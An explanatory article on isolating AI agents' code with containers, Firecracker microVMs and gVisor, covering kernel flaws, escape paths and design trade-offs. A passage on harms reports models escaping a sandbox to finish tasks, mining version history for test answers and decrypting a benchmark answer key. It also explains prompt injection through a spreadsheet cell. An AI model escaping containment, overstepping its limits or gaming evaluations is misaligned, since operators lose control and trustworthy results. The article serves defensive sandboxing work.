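# MicroVMs, gVisor and Hyper-V isolation for AI agents: how they work and how to choose

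## Why does an agent need more than a container?

An act-capable agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run code, browse the web or operate a computer. The model produces text, and a program around it runs some of that text as commands. Since nobody reads most of those commands beforehand, operators run them in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, machines and services the commands can reach. The main kinds of strong sandbox are microVMs, which are very small virtual machines run by programs such as Amazon's Firecracker; gVisor, a substitute kernel from Google that runs as an ordinary program; and virtual machines on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. Containers are more familiar, easier to use and have less overhead, but they isolate commands less strongly because programs inside them make requests directly to the host's kernel.

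### What happens when a script runs

Suppose someone uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks an agent which regions lost money. The model writes a Python script, and the agent's tool runs it as a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The process can add and sort numbers within that memory, but for nearly everything else it depends on the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. To open the spreadsheet, the process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor switches into a privileged mode, and the kernel finds the file, checks whether the account running the script may read it, and copies the bytes into the script's memory. Saving a chart or fetching an exchange rate from the web takes further system calls.

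Without a sandbox, a script has all the rights of the account that started it. On a laptop, that account can usually read the owner's documents, the browser profile and the keys for logging in to other machines.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. On Linux, three kernel features impose most of these restrictions. Namespaces change what the script can see. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover process IDs, the file tree, networks, users, host names, message queues, clocks and control groups. Each type gives the processes inside it what appears to be their own copy of a global resource. The spreadsheet script would see a file tree with Python and one spreadsheet in it, and a process list with little besides itself.

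Control groups (cgroups) cap the memory and processor time the container can use, so an endless loop in the script does not starve other workloads on the host.

Seccomp filters limit which system calls a script can make. A small program inside the kernel checks the number and arguments of each call, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. It cannot follow a pointer into the script's memory, so it can detect that the script is trying to open a file but not which file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes and states that it “isn't a sandbox” itself. Docker says its default filter disables around 44 of more than 300 calls. The filter blocks some of these because they act on resources that have no namespace, for example by using the kernel's key store or setting the system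 date.

### One kernel for everybody

That leaves the script with more than 250 system calls into the host's kernel, which every other container on the machine shares. Those calls and the code behind them are the container's attack surface, meaning everything that untrusted code can reach across the boundary. Namespaces, cgroups and seccomp are part of the same kernel, so a single kernel flaw can compromise both the sandbox and whatever it protects. The gVisor project describes a workload confined this way as “only one system call away from host compromise”. The project is promoting its own alternative, but there was an example in 2026.

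On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in a kernel module through which ordinary programs can use the kernel's encryption routines. The flaw let any local user become root, the administrator account. It affected practically every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017, according to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. A security notice from UCLA (2026) warned that an attacker could escape from a compromised container to its host and, on shared infrastructure, endanger other tenants, the customers whose work runs on the same hardware. Kernel developers had committed a fix on 1 April, but on 30 April no distribution had shipped it, an exploit was public, and UCLA was passing on reports of attacks.

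Rebuilding the containers would not have helped, because a container image does not include the kernel it runs on, as Broadcom's *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* explains. Operators had to fix the host by updating its kernel or, until an update existed, disabling the kernel's encryption module. In a bulletin on Copy Fail and related flaws, AWS (2026) promised patched kernels for training jobs launched after 20 May on SageMaker, its machine-learning service. A spreadsheet script does not need the encryption module, but it could still reach it from an ordinary container on an unpatched host.

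A tight enough seccomp filter can stop a kernel attack from inside a container, but it is hard to know in advance what the filter must block. For Copy Fail, CERT-EU advised blocking the relevant type of network socket, and judged that this stops the attack even on an unpatched kernel. Docker's default filter now includes that block, but the entry cites Copy Fail, so it was added after the flaw was found. Docker's entries for io_uring, a fast input and output interface, likewise cite flaws that allowed escapes from containers. gVisor's developers argue that a filter adds little protection unless someone fits it to a particular program, and that a filter loose enough for all programs has to expose most of the kernel. Fitting a filter to an agent's script is especially hard because the model writes the script moments before it runs, and the next script may make quite different system calls.

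The large cloud companies do not rely on containers to isolate untrusted code. In November 2025, after researchers disclosed three flaws in runc, a program that starts containers, AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) stated that AWS does not consider containers a security boundary and isolates its customers from one another by other means. Google Cloud took a similar position in its bulletin on Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), a kernel flaw that gives a local user root on the host. Standard clusters on Ubuntu machines were exposed, while clusters using GKE Sandbox, Google's hosted form of gVisor, were not. Machines running Google's own Container-Optimized OS were also unaffected, so gVisor was not the only effective protection. Both companies sell stronger isolation, which is a reason to discount their advice a little, but less of a reason to doubt AWS's account of how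 it separates its own customers.

People are still finding many flaws in the Linux kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, from Depthfirst, a company that sells AI-based security. The count alone is weak evidence, since many kernel bugs are in code that a container cannot reach. One flaw that Cybernews describes, which developers patched in July, requires network-administration rights that an ordinary container lacks. That flaw matters more for how it was found, because an AI system run by the security firm XBOW discovered it in code that human reviewers had largely ignored. If automated search keeps reaching such code, every host with a shared kernel will need patching more often and faster.

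### A kernel of its own

A virtual machine gives the script a separate kernel. The physical computer is the host, and the system running inside the virtual machine is the guest. A hypervisor uses processor features to run the guest and isolate its memory. A program called the virtual machine monitor (VMM) sets up the guest and emulates devices such as a disk and a network card.

When the script opens the spreadsheet inside a virtual machine, its system call goes only to the guest's kernel, which requests some blocks from the virtual disk. The processor then leaves the guest (a VM exit), and the VMM reads the data from a file on the host. The host's kernel still does some work for the script, but the script no longer chooses the host's system calls or their arguments. gVisor's *Security Model* makes this point about both virtual machines and gVisor.

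A flaw like Copy Fail inside the guest would give the script root access to a virtual machine that holds one spreadsheet. To get further, an attacker would need another flaw in the hypervisor, the VMM or the host code behind the virtual devices. *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, published by SC Media in July 2026, reported such a flaw in Linux's own hypervisor. It mainly threatened hosts that let guests run their own virtual machines.

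### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own sandboxes, *How we contain Claude across products*, sorts the risks by whether the user, the model or an outsider starts the harm.

User misuse can be careless or malicious. A careless user might ask for a destructive command without understanding it, or tell the agent to skip a check that seems annoying. On a laptop, such a request can damage anything the user's account can. A malicious user is a bigger problem on a hosted service, because the agent may run that person's code on the provider's hardware, next to other people's work.

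Model misbehaviour means a harmful act that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. The company observes that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, often restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A script that a model writes to get around a restriction can access anything its process can, whether or not the task requires it.

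Outside attackers can target an agent through what it reads and installs. In prompt injection, a file, web page or tool result contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. A cell in the sales spreadsheet could contain such instructions without the person who uploaded the file noticing. Attackers can also use conventional methods, such as tampering with a software package that the script installs or attacking the programs that surround the agent. A successful attacker can access whatever the script can access and, if the network is open, send data out.

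Whoever starts it, the harm is carried out by a process making system calls. A boundary around that process works regardless of motive, which is an advantage over defences that must judge what the agent is trying to do. Those defences have improved a great deal but still fail some of the time. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions. Human review is unreliable as well. Claude Code users approved around 93% of permission prompts, and although many of those requests were presumably harmless, Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. These are Anthropic's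 figures for its own products, and there is no reason to think they overstate the products' weaknesses.

### Whose machine is at risk

A provider that runs agents on its own servers has to protect its hosts, because a script that takes over a host may reach the provider's internal network and every customer on that machine. The provider also has to keep its customers, or tenants, apart. One customer's data can leak even if the host stays intact, for example when two customers' scripts share a sandbox, so gVisor's developers advise putting different customers' work in different sandboxes. Anthropic runs code from claude.ai, its chat service, in gVisor on isolated servers, and says the purpose is to protect its own infrastructure and to protect tenants from one another. This setup doesn't need to protect the user's computer, because none of the code runs there.

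An agent on the user's own machine presents almost the reverse problem. There are usually no other tenants, and the documents and keys that need protecting are in the same account the agent runs under. A script can read them with ordinary permissions, without exploiting a kernel flaw. Rules about files and network access therefore matter more here than a second kernel, although a second kernel is one way to enforce them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for this situation, built from Linux's existing access controls. The sandbox needs no administrator rights and added about five milliseconds to a program's start time on the workstation used for testing. The design assumes the host's kernel is secure and does not try to protect against vulnerabilities in it. That seems defensible for a developer running a personal agent, but not for a company renting space to strangers.

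Anthropic also varies the isolation boundary according to who uses the agent. Claude Code, whose typical user can read shell commands, has a sandbox built from the operating system's controls. Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work, runs its code in a full virtual machine. The only host folders that the virtual machine can access are the workspace the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings.

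### A scale of isolation

The table sets out the available boundaries from the lightest to the heaviest, with the spreadsheet script inside each.

| Option | Kernel that answers the script | What separates the script from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | Access rules that the host's kernel enforces |
| Container | The host's | Namespaces, cgroups and a seccomp filter, all in the host's kernel |
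| gVisor | A substitute written in Go, running as an ordinary process | The substitute kernel, then a short list of permitted host calls |
| MicroVM | The guest's | The hypervisor and a VMM with very few virtual devices |
| Full virtual machine | The guest's | The hypervisor and a VMM with a fuller set of virtual devices |
| Separate physical machine | Its own, on its own hardware | The network |

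Heavier isolation is generally stronger, but not always. The biggest gain comes in moving from a container to gVisor, which stops the script from dealing with the host's kernel directly. Other neighbouring options can rank either way. A process sandbox with a strict filter may expose less of the kernel than a container with the default one. A full virtual machine has more devices than a microVM, and each one adds attack surface. gVisor's developers, comparing it with rival products, also note that the code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, so virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer. Only a separate physical machine removes the shared processor, through which one program can sometimes infer another's data from side effects such as timing.

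WebAssembly and V8 isolates are outside this scale because they suit code that doesn't need a full operating system. WebAssembly is a portable program format whose code can use only the memory and functions that its runtime provides, and V8 isolates are separate compartments inside Google's JavaScript engine. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* describes a technical preview of a WebAssembly sandbox for JavaScript and Python written by agents. This might be enough for totalling a spreadsheet, but probably not for an agent that expects a shell and a package manager.

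## How does a microVM work?

The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open-source software in November 2018. AWS wanted to let many customers run any Linux program on the same server. The paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that containers became safer only by blocking system calls that some programs need, and that ordinary virtual machines used too much memory and started too slowly. So AWS kept KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, and wrote a new virtual machine monitor (VMM) to replace QEMU, the general-purpose VMM that most similar projects used.

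KVM and the VMM divide the work. KVM runs inside the host's kernel and uses the virtualisation features of Intel and AMD processors to add a guest mode to Linux, as Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues explain in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*. In guest mode, the guest's kernel and programs run directly on the processor at nearly full speed. When the guest does something it can't finish alone, such as using a disk, the processor leaves guest mode and KVM takes over. KVM handles most of these exits itself but passes input and output to the VMM, an ordinary process on the host.

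Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, so an operator can list the microVMs on a host with the Linux command `ps` and stop one by killing its process. Inside the process, one thread receives the operator's commands, another emulates devices, and each virtual processor has its own thread.

### From launch to a running script

To run the spreadsheet script in a microVM, a hosted service first needs a Linux kernel file and a disk image that holds Python and the spreadsheet. It then starts the jailer, a companion program that sets up a bare environment around itself and runs Firecracker there.

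According to Firecracker's documentation from when the jailer used version 1 of cgroups, the jailer starts as root, checks the paths it received and closes any files it inherited. It then creates a directory for this one microVM, copies the Firecracker program into it and sets up cgroups with any limits the operator chose. Next, it makes the new directory the root of its own file tree and unmounts the old root, so the process has no path to the rest of the host's files. Inside the directory, it creates two device files, one for KVM and one for virtual network interfaces. It can also enter separate namespaces for networks and process IDs. Finally, it switches from root to an unprivileged account and executes Firecracker.

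Firecracker can't open anything outside that directory, so the operator has to copy or link the kernel and the disk image into it beforehand. Firecracker can run without the jailer, but its *Production Host Setup Recommendations* strongly advise using the jailer in production, with a dedicated account.

Namespaces, cgroups and seccomp filters confine Firecracker as they do containers, but Firecracker is a known program, so its seccomp filter can allow little beyond what it needs. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that this filter allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control commands, of which KVM required 22. Docker's default filter allows more than 250 system calls. Firecracker's documentation now describes a separate filter for each kind of thread, and the filters on the device and processor threads take effect just before any guest code runs. Debug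 builds have no default filters, so they aren't suitable for production.

When Firecracker starts, it opens a local socket and waits for instructions. The service sends it the locations of the kernel and the disk image, and can also set the amount of memory, the number of processors and the network connection. The service can do all this in advance and send the start command only when a script arrives.

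To create the virtual machine, Firecracker opens KVM's device file and reserves part of its own memory to serve as the guest's physical memory. The guest's kernel keeps page tables, which the processor uses to translate memory addresses. KVM sets up a second set of page tables, and the processor translates every address it gets from the guest's tables through KVM's tables as well. KVM's tables cover only the memory reserved for this guest, so nothing the guest's kernel writes in its own tables can produce an address elsewhere in the host's memory.

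An ordinary computer starts by running firmware, which looks for a disk and loads an operating system from it. Firecracker has no firmware and instead copies the kernel straight into guest memory, sets the virtual processor to the kernel's first instruction, and has KVM run it. The kernel that AWS recommends contains few drivers beyond those for Firecracker's own devices, and no loadable modules. The kernel then mounts its disk image and starts the first program. The launch takes a fraction of a second, and a service can shorten it further by resuming a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted.

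In an agent sandbox, the first program would typically start a small server that receives scripts, runs them as processes and returns their output. In AWS's Lambda service, each microVM has a comparable helper that communicates over TCP/IP with a manager process on the host. Agache and colleagues single out that connection as important for security because it joins one customer's microVM to a control system that serves all customers. In an agent service, an attacker can likewise exploit a bug in the host program that reads the sandbox's output, without touching the hypervisor.

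### One read from the disk

When the script opens and reads the spreadsheet, its system calls go to the guest's kernel. If the kernel has the file in memory from an earlier read, it copies the bytes to the script without involving the host. Otherwise, the guest's file system finds which blocks of the disk hold the file.

The disk is a virtio device. Virtio is an open standard for virtual devices, maintained by the standards body OASIS, and *virtio v1.2* defines the interface between a driver in the guest and the device it uses. The guest and VMM exchange requests through queues in the guest's memory. For this read, the guest's driver adds an entry to a queue with the starting position on the disk, the memory address for the data, and a byte for reporting success or failure. It then writes to an address that belongs to the virtual disk.

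That write makes the processor leave guest mode. KVM recognises the address and wakes Firecracker's device thread, which reads the entry from the queue. Firecracker has to check every number in the entry, because a hostile guest can put anything there, including a position beyond the end of the disk or an address outside its own memory. Firecracker also applies the operator's rate limits. Each operation uses part of an allowance that refills over time, so one busy guest doesn't take disk access or the host's processor time from its neighbours.

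If the request passes, Firecracker makes an ordinary system call to read from the disk image, which is a file on the host. The host's kernel fetches the data, and Firecracker puts it in the guest's memory, records success and has KVM send the guest an interrupt. The guest's kernel then copies the data to the script, which has been waiting as it would for a read from a normal disk.

During this exchange, the host's kernel handles a request for bytes from one large file and never interprets the guest's file names, directories or permissions. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can use the host's file system directly can also reach its bugs. This is less convenient because a Firecracker guest can't open a folder on the host, so the service has to put the spreadsheet into a disk image or send it through a connection.

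### What has to fail before the script reaches the host

AWS treats the guest kernel as untrusted from the start, so an operator can give an agent root inside the guest without changing what the host relies on.

One way for an attacker in the guest to reach the host is through Firecracker. The attacker must first exploit a flaw in its device emulation code to take control of the Firecracker process. That process has access to the guest's memory, disk image and network connection, which the attacker already had. To get further, the attacker must escape the jailer's restrictions, probably by exploiting another flaw in the host's kernel, using only the few system calls that the filter allows.

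Anthropic reported a flaw of this kind to AWS in 2026. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an error in one way of connecting virtual devices might have let someone with root in the guest crash Firecracker or run code on the host. Running code also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. No AWS service was affected, and versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the flaw. Three months earlier, AWS had disclosed a flaw in the jailer, which AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls a second line of defence. The flaw allowed someone to overwrite files on the host. The jailer runs with root privileges, so operators need to patch it as promptly as Firecracker.

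An attacker can also escape through KVM. Because KVM is part of the host's kernel, a serious enough flaw in it gives the attacker immediate control of the host. The jailer can't prevent this because it confines a process, not the kernel. The long-dormant flaw that SC Media reported was in KVM. At the time of the Firecracker paper, KVM had about 120,000 lines of code, more than twice as many as Firecracker. Every microVM on a host depends on the same copy of KVM.

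The rest of the host's kernel is also shared. It schedules the virtual processors, manages memory, carries network packets and reads the disk images. AWS could have written its own versions of these parts to rely on less of Linux, but Agache and colleagues preferred components already proven under heavy use, and accepted having to trust more code. They also cite research which found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and say that in their experience a VMM mostly uses that code. This is a fair reason to expect fewer problems than with a container, where a script can make any system call available to it, however obscure.

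Guests share the physical processor too, and KVM's page tables don't stop data from leaking through it. To reduce this risk, AWS turns off simultaneous multithreading (SMT) on the servers that run Lambda's microVMs. SMT lets two hardware threads share a core.

### Which devices a guest gets

The 2020 paper lists four kinds of emulated device: a network card, a disk, a serial port and a partial keyboard controller. An early edition of Firecracker's FAQ also lists four, but a later edition lists six, and the release notes for versions 1.15.0 and 1.16.0 mention several more. The following list combines these sources for a PC-type processor. Many of the devices are optional.

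| Device | What it is for | What emulates it |
|---|---|---|
| virtio-block | A disk | Firecracker |
| virtio-pmem | A disk that the guest can use like memory | Firecracker |
| virtio-net | A network card | Firecracker |
| virtio-vsock | A direct connection between programs in the guest and on the host | Firecracker |
| virtio-balloon | Returning unused memory to the host | Firecracker |
| virtio-mem | Adding or removing memory while the guest runs | Firecracker |
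| virtio-rng | Random numbers | Firecracker |
| Serial console | Text output, mainly for logs | Firecracker |
| Keyboard controller | Stopping the microVM | Firecracker |
| VMGenID and VMClock | Signalling that the guest has resumed from a snapshot | Firecracker |
| Interrupt controllers and timer | Basic hardware that a kernel needs in order to run | KVM |

The interrupt controllers and timer are in KVM for speed. Unixism's *How AWS Firecracker works* (2019) points out that switching from KVM to a separate process is slow, and a guest uses these devices constantly.

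Leaving out everything else keeps the reachable code small. In 2020, Firecracker's keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines, its serial port about 250 and its virtio disk about 1,400. All of Firecracker was around 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. QEMU had over 1.4 million lines and more than 40 emulated devices. This comparison somewhat overstates Firecracker's advantage, since much of QEMU's code supports other processors or devices that a particular guest doesn't have. But an operator of Firecracker doesn't have to work out which of that code the guest can't reach.

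Each added device reduces this advantage. Firecracker's release notes for version 1.16.0, from mid-2026, include two examples. Before the fixes, a guest could use the random-number device to make Firecracker take up too much of the host's memory, and could use the balloon device's statistics to stall the thread that handles devices. Both bugs let a guest consume resources that the operator meant to limit, though neither let it escape the VM. Operators can reduce such risks by not enabling devices they don't need.

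Support for PCI, the standard way of attaching devices to a PC, is the biggest departure from the 2020 design, which left it out. Firecracker added it as an option in version 1.13.0, according to its release notes. By default, the guest still communicates with each virtio device through a fixed range of memory addresses. With the option on, the same devices appear on a virtual PCI bus, which permits a more efficient kind of interrupt, the reason the developer bchalios gave for the change. The guest's kernel must also support PCI, and in March 2026 bchalios (2026) proposed adding it to the kernels of E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents. Version 1.16.0 adds a preview feature for attaching PCI disks and network cards to a running microVM.

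CVE-2026-5747 was a flaw in this PCI code. MicroVMs with the default setting were not affected, and AWS advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to turn PCI off, although this reduces speed somewhat. An agent that runs short scripts probably gains little from PCI, while one that builds large software projects might benefit from the faster disk.

### What the missing devices cost

A Firecracker guest has no screen, sound card or USB port. Firecracker is derived from crosvm, the VMM that Google wrote for Chrome OS, which offers a graphics adapter, audio streams, virtual input devices and USB passthrough. AWS deleted the USB and graphics drivers when it adapted the code. An agent can still operate a desktop in a Firecracker guest, but software inside the guest has to draw the screen and send the image over the network.

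Firecracker has no firmware and can't boot arbitrary kernels, and Agache and colleagues wrote that running Windows on it would take significant changes. At the time, Firecracker also couldn't move a running guest from one server to another.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most awkward omission for AI work. A VMM can give a guest direct use of a physical GPU through passthrough, in which the guest's own driver controls the card. Linux's interface for this is VFIO. Firecracker's new PCI support doesn't provide passthrough, because the devices on the virtual bus are the same emulated virtio devices as before. An experimental version did pass a GPU through to a guest, but following its instructions means running Firecracker without the jailer or seccomp, which removes the protection around the VMM.

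Passthrough also conflicts with the way Firecracker saves memory. Firecracker normally lets the host supply memory only as the guest uses it, and AWS has run Lambda with guests promised ten times the memory and processor time the server had. With passthrough, the physical card can write to guest memory at any time, so the host generally has to keep all of that memory in place. Most agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model usually runs elsewhere and the sandbox only runs the model's commands.

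### Relatives of Firecracker

Cloud Hypervisor, a VMM that began at Intel, shares a lot of Rust code with Firecracker and also uses KVM. It supports many of the devices that AWS left out of Firecracker. Cloud Hypervisor's *Device Model* lists VFIO passthrough, which can give a guest a GPU, and devices emulated in a separate host process. One of these devices shares a folder with the guest. For an agent that edits many files, this is simpler than building disk images, but it exposes host file-sharing code to the guest, which Firecracker deliberately avoids.

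Cloud Hypervisor limits its own system calls with seccomp, but has no counterpart to Firecracker's jailer. *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor*, by the hosting company Northflank, concludes that security isn't a meaningful reason to prefer either one for most uses. That seems reasonable if both guests have only a disk and a network card and the operator confines both processes. It's less convincing once a guest has a shared folder or a physical device.

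QEMU supports the widest range of guests. It can emulate displays, sound and USB, and it runs operating systems that expect a complete PC. This makes it a larger program that needs more from the host. Agache and colleagues cite a study that found it uses up to 270 different system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu release examined. QEMU also has a machine type named “microvm”, with a small set of system devices. According to QEMU's documentation, firmware can't boot from the simple kind of virtio disk this machine uses, so the operator has to supply a kernel from the host, much as with Firecracker. The machine still enables some older devices by default for compatibility. “MicroVM” is therefore best understood as a style of virtual machine, and a comparison of products should cover which devices each guest has.

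Kata Containers is a container runtime, the program that a system such as Docker or Kubernetes uses to start a container. It runs on top of a VMM and puts each container, or group of related containers, inside a virtual machine. Because it follows the common standard for containers, a team can keep its existing images and deployment tools. Kata originally used QEMU, and version 1.5 added Firecracker, as AWS's open-source blog reported. Firecracker can't share folders, so Kata has to present the container's files to it as a disk. How much code a guest can reach also depends on which VMM Kata uses.

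Libkrun packages a VMM as a library, so developers can build virtual machines into their own programs. The process that starts the guest becomes its VMM and doesn't return to its earlier work. go-microvm, a tool that runs container images with libkrun, therefore starts a second process for the guest and keeps its own logic in the first. Libkrun also works on Macs, where it uses Apple's hypervisor instead of KVM, which makes it attractive for agents on personal computers. Ignition, a microVM project for macOS modelled on Firecracker, took its code for Apple's hypervisor from libkrun. However, a VMM that starts inside a user's own program runs with that user's permissions unless the developer restricts it, so a flaw in device emulation could expose the documents and keys that the sandbox was meant to protect.

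### Why a microVM needs bare metal or nested virtualisation

All the Linux programs above rely on KVM for speed and isolation, and KVM relies on the processor's virtualisation features. On a physical, or bare-metal, server, the host's kernel can use those features directly. Firecracker then needs only permission to read and write KVM's device file. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* shows how to launch it on a bare-metal machine. AWS moved Lambda to bare-metal servers when it adopted Firecracker.

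Most rented cloud servers are already virtual machines. The provider's hypervisor uses the processor's virtualization features to run them, but may not make those features available to the customer. KVM can't work without them, so Firecracker can't start, however powerful the server is.

With nested virtualisation, the provider makes the features available inside the rented machine. Ordinary PC processors support only one level of hypervisor in hardware, so the provider's hypervisor has to imitate the features for the customer's KVM. When the spreadsheet script reads from its disk, the processor first exits to the provider's hypervisor, which determines that the customer's KVM should handle the exit and resumes the rented machine so that it can. KVM's response can cause further exits before the script continues. Calculations in memory slow down much less because they seldom cause an exit.

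An attacker who escapes from a nested microVM gets into the rented machine but still has to get past the provider's hypervisor to reach the physical server. This protects the provider and its other customers, but not the operator's other microVMs on the same rented machine, which share its kernel and KVM. An operator who runs agents for several customers still has to patch that kernel quickly.

Imitating a processor's virtualisation features is also complicated, and it exposes code in the outer hypervisor that an ordinary guest can't reach. The KVM flaw that SC Media reported mainly threatened hosts that allowed nesting. After a series of serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel, iximiuz Labs turned off nested virtualisation, which made its online course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* unavailable. Any provider that lets strangers nest virtual machines on shared servers has to decide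 whether to accept that risk. An operator who can get neither nesting nor bare metal needs a sandbox that works without virtualisation hardware, and gVisor is the main candidate.

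## How does gVisor work?

gVisor doesn't need virtualisation hardware because it gives the script a second kernel without giving it a second machine. Google released it as open-source software in 2018, and in October 2026 the developers announced on gVisor's *Blog* that they are donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation. The main part of gVisor is the Sentry, a program in the language Go that reimplements Linux's system calls from scratch. It has its own process table, memory management, file systems, signal handling and network code, and it answers the system calls of every program in the sandbox. On the host, it is an ordinary process with few rights.

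Operators start a sandbox with runsc, a container runtime that replaces runc under Docker or Kubernetes, so they can keep their existing images and tools. runsc usually needs root to set up the network, but it restarts itself without those privileges before any untrusted code runs. Each sandbox has one Sentry, and each container in it has a Gofer, a helper process that manages the container's files and has slightly more access to the host than the Sentry does. Running `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log, is an easy way to check that a sandbox uses gVisor, because the Sentry generates a joke log with lines such as "Searching for needles in stacks...".

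### A call that the Sentry answers alone

Suppose the spreadsheet script needs its own process ID, which programs often use to name temporary files. The script runs directly on the processor until it makes the `getpid` system call. A seccomp filter that gVisor has attached to the process stops the call, whereas Docker's filter lets most calls through. Instead of running the call, the host's kernel sends the script's thread a SIGSYS signal. A small signal handler that gVisor has placed in the process then passes the call to the Sentry, as gVisor's *The systrap platform* describes.

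The Sentry finds the script in its own process table and returns the process ID listed there. That ID exists only inside the sandbox, so someone listing processes on the host wouldn't see it. gVisor's developers give this as an example of a call that leads to no host system call. The lookup itself doesn't need one, but with this method of interception the host's kernel still has to run the filter and deliver the signal.

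Some system calls require a call to the host even when they involve only the sandbox. If the script waits for another program in the sandbox to write to a pipe, the Sentry manages the pipe, but Go's runtime may call the host's `futex` to put a thread to sleep until data arrives. The `futex` call gives the host's kernel no information about the pipe.

### A call that needs the host

Opening the spreadsheet works differently because the file is on the host. Before the script starts, the Gofer builds a directory tree containing only the container's files and uses that tree as its root directory. The Sentry uses an empty directory as its root, so it can't open a host file by its path.

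In gVisor's original design, the call then goes through these steps:

1. The filter and the signal handler pass the script's `open` call to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own record of the directory tree and sends a request to the Gofer.
3. The Gofer opens the file on the host and sends back a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file.
4. The Sentry keeps that descriptor and gives the script a different one from its own table.

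When the script reads the file, the Sentry makes a `read` call on the host's descriptor and copies the bytes into the script's memory. The host's file system has to find and open the individual file, which it doesn't do for files inside a microVM's disk image, so more of the host's file system code runs.

Since 2023, gVisor has by default used directfs, a mode that removes the Gofer from most of this exchange. The Gofer gives the Sentry a file descriptor for each mounted directory at the start. The Sentry then opens the spreadsheet itself by calling the host's `openat` with a path relative to one of those directories. In tests by gVisor (2023), directfs cut the running time of some realistic workloads by 12%.

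By default, gVisor writes changes to the container's root file system to an overlay, a separate layer that leaves the original files unchanged, according to its *Filesystem* documentation. Folders that the operator mounts from the host have no overlay unless the operator asks for one, so an agent that deletes the wrong file there also deletes it from the host.

### Which host calls the Sentry can still make

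gVisor attaches a second, much stricter seccomp filter to the Sentry itself. The table gives the main kinds of host operation and the settings that affect them.

| Operation on the host | By default | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files that are already open | Allowed | |
| Opening files and creating directories among the container's files | Allowed | Turning directfs off forbids it |
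| Copying and closing file descriptors | Allowed | |
| Waiting, timers and signals | Allowed | |
| Exchanging packets with a virtual network device | Allowed | Unnecessary with host networking or no network |
| Creating network sockets | Forbidden | Host networking allows it |
| Starting another program | Forbidden | Some configurations make exceptions |
| Sending commands to a GPU driver | Forbidden | GPU support allows selected commands |

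The script can still start programs and open network connections, because the Sentry has its own code for handling these requests, which in a container would go directly to the host's kernel.

The purpose of gVisor's design is to keep this interface narrow. A kernel exploit usually depends on an unusual call, or on carefully chosen arguments to a common one, and in gVisor the Sentry determines which calls reach the host's kernel and with what arguments. To attack that kernel, an attacker would normally have to take control of the Sentry first and then find a flaw that the permitted calls can reach. Copy Fail, for example, required a special type of network socket. With default networking, the Sentry's filter blocks it from creating any socket, so even an attacker who controlled the Sentry could not attack the kernel that way. gVisor's *GPU Support* makes a similar case for CVE-2022-0185,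 an older kernel flaw that depends on system calls for namespaces and capabilities. The Sentry handles those calls itself for programs in the sandbox, and the filter stops it from making them to the host's kernel.

The Sentry and Linux share no code, so they are unlikely to have the same bug. But the Sentry is an additional kernel that can have its own bugs. Most kernels are written in C, but the Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels. gVisor's developers also keep code that bypasses Go's protections in files with "unsafe" in the name, allow no C code in the Sentry, and constantly test it with malformed input. These measures don't rule out logic errors, which can occur in many parts of a kernel.

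### What directfs changes

With directfs off, the Sentry's filter blocks file-system calls completely. An attacker who takes over the Sentry can read and write files that are already open, but has to go through the Gofer, a separate process, for anything else.

With directfs on, the filter must allow calls such as `openat` and `mkdirat`, and the Sentry gets the same privileges as the Gofer, including one that overrides ordinary file permissions. An attacker who controls the Sentry can therefore call the host's file-system code directly. The filter still requires an option that refuses symbolic links, and the Sentry has no access to the host's `/proc` directory and holds file descriptors only for the container's own directories. gVisor's developers say they now depend less on the system-call filter and more on Linux's isolation of file systems.

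This is a concession, because that isolation is part of the kernel that gVisor is supposed to protect. gVisor's security principles still include a rule that the Sentry can't open new files, but this is now true only when directfs is off. Leaving directfs on, as it is by default, seems reasonable for most operators, since an attacker still has to take over the Sentry before this matters. Turning it off makes more sense for a service that runs strangers' code and rarely touches files, because the service would lose little speed.

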